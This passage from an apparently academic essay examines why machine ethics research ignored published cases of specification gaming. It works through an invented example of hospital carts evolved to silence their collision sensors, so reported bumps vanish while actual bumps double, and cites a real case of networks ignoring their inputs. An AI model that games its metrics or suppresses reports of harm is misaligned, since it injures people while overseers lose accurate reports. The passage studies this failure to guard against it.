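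The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They describe machine ethics itself as several clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with the other clusters. One cluster translates ethical theories into logic, for example, and another uses modern machine learning. In a footnote, they exclude the term "Friendly AI" from their search and credit it to Yampolskiy, although Yudkowsky had used it in a title in 2001. This small error suggests that machine ethics had little contact with the AI risk literature.

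Other evidence points the opposite way. Howard and Muntean planned to use NEAT, a method developed by two contributors to the 2018 collection. KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, groups research articles into classes and ranks the articles in each class partly by how many of their references are also in that class. The top two in one class are Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala's 2015 survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk, and P. C. Hew's 2014 article arguing that foreseeable technology could not produce artificial moral agents. The class includes 28 of the survey's references (47%) and 13 of Hew's (76%). At least some writers on AI risk and on moral machines therefore drew on the same literature.

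Separation between the fields also can't explain why writers on AI risk used the cases and machine ethicists didn't, since the writers on AI risk were no closer to the conferences on evolved hardware. Separation probably explains why nobody brought the cases to machine ethicists' attention, but not why the machine ethicists who came close to the cases still passed over them. To explain that, we have to look at what they wanted to know.

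### Reasons not to expect a link

Machine ethicists arguably overlooked nothing they should have seen. The anecdotes concern mindless search on toy problems. A simulated tower of blocks that falls over for ten seconds has no beliefs or duties and can't hurt anyone. The designers of a medical adviser that chooses between two options could reasonably have thought the tower irrelevant to that adviser, and they would have been largely right.

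Machine ethics also had other aims. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality* notes that work on the subject can take an engineering or a scientific approach. Some researchers cited by Tolmeijer and colleagues wanted to implement ethical theories to understand them better. A program that exposes a contradiction in utilitarianism serves that purpose even if it would behave badly in a hospital.

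Hindsight makes the link look more obvious than it was. Lehman and colleagues warn that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who failed to foresee an exploit. Machine ethicists deserve the same allowance, because in 2005 they had as much reason to read economists on badly designed bonuses or engineers on faulty sensors as to read about evolved exploits. The exploits stand out now because reward hacking has become a practical problem for the companies that train language models.

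The objection about toy problems is weaker here, because many of the agents that machine ethicists proposed were simple too, and the exploits required no intelligence. It is a good reply to anyone who infers from Sims's creatures that a superintelligent machine will be dangerous. Theorists can be excused for not using the evidence because their aims were different, but that excuse does not cover those who proposed to breed or train moral agents for use among people.

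The point about hindsight is the strongest of the three, and it is largely convincing for the period up to about 2014. It is much weaker after 2018, because by then the collection and Krakovna's list were free to read, the problem had a name, and machine ethicists were designing rewards themselves.

### Carts bred to report fewer collisions

An invented case shows what the precedent could have changed. A hospital breeds controllers for carts that carry linen. The carts sometimes bump into people, and a pressure sensor in the bumper detects each bump. Door sills shake the sensor too, so the engineers let each controller's genome set the force below which the cart ignores a reading. A cart's score for a shift is

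score = deliveries − 5 × reported bumps

Three kinds of cart compete. Careful carts slow down near people. Numb carts have set the threshold so high that they report nothing, and they never slow down.

| Cart | Deliveries | Actual bumps | Reported bumps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Careful | 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Numb | 24 | 4 | 0 | 24 |

If the score counted actual bumps, numb carts would score 4 and careful carts would win. Suppose instead that the hospital uses the reported figures. Suppose also that the carts start out 90% ordinary, 9% careful and 1% numb, and that each cart leaves copies in proportion to its score.

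| Generation | Numb carts | Reported bumps per cart | Actual bumps per cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 11% | 1.48 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 55% | 0.59 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.04 | 3.83 |

Reported harm almost disappears while actual harm doubles. Careful carts also spread at first, reaching 22% in generation 5, so someone inspecting the carts early would find some real improvement.

Everyone in this hospital agrees that the carts should stop hitting people. But raising the penalty for a bump would increase what a cart gains by not reporting it. If an ethicist argued that 5 deliveries was too few and the hospital raised the penalty to 8, the careful carts' score would fall to 12.8 while the numb carts' stayed at 24, so the numb carts would spread even faster.

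Evolution has dropped inconvenient inputs in real experiments. Lehman and colleagues report one in which Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which foods were poisonous. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed, including which food was in front of them. The experimenters had always alternated safe and poisonous items, so a network could score well just by reversing its last response. They fixed this by randomising the order.

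An engineer who knew the published cases could have run a simple check before breeding any carts: unplug the bumper of a fast cart and score it. It would get 24, more than any cart that registered its bumps properly. The obvious fix is to put the threshold beyond the genome's control, just as Lenat put part of Eurisko's code beyond the program's control. Carts might then evolve to hit people with their sides, which have no sensor. Counting bumps from ceiling cameras or staff reports would be safer, because the carts don't produce those records. Selection would still favour carts that bumped people where the cameras couldn't see, so someone would have to keep checking how the highest-scoring carts behaved.

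A machine ethics design is open to this failure if learning or selection changes the agent and the score depends on readings that the agent can influence. The 22 reward-based designs that Vishwanath and colleagues list meet the first condition. Many of them run in small simulated worlds where the program registers harm directly, so they would meet the second condition only if someone moved them onto robots that had to detect harm themselves. Howard and Muntean's networks learn from verdicts that people have already given, which the networks cannot alter. They are therefore safe from this exploit, though not from others, unless someone lets them keep evolving based on their own reports.

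Designs that predict the results of their actions are at risk of specification gaming in fewer cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a robot, built by Alan Winfield and colleagues, that simulates each possible action and intervenes if a person is about to walk into a hole. It will fail to help if its sensors miss the person, but nothing in its design favours missing people. That would change if it ranked actions by predicted sensor readings instead of by who would fall, because turning away would then score as well as a rescue.

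The failure does not apply to much of the field's early work. The Andersons' medical adviser uses ratings that a person enters. The program Truth-Teller compares cases about whether to lie, and Bringsjord's robots act only on what they can prove. A bumper that didn't register collisions would mislead any robot that relied on it, including one that followed rules. But nothing in these designs rewards the fault, so it would not spread from one machine to the next. It could spread if an engineer later used evolution to tune a rule-based robot's thresholds, even if all its rules were sound.
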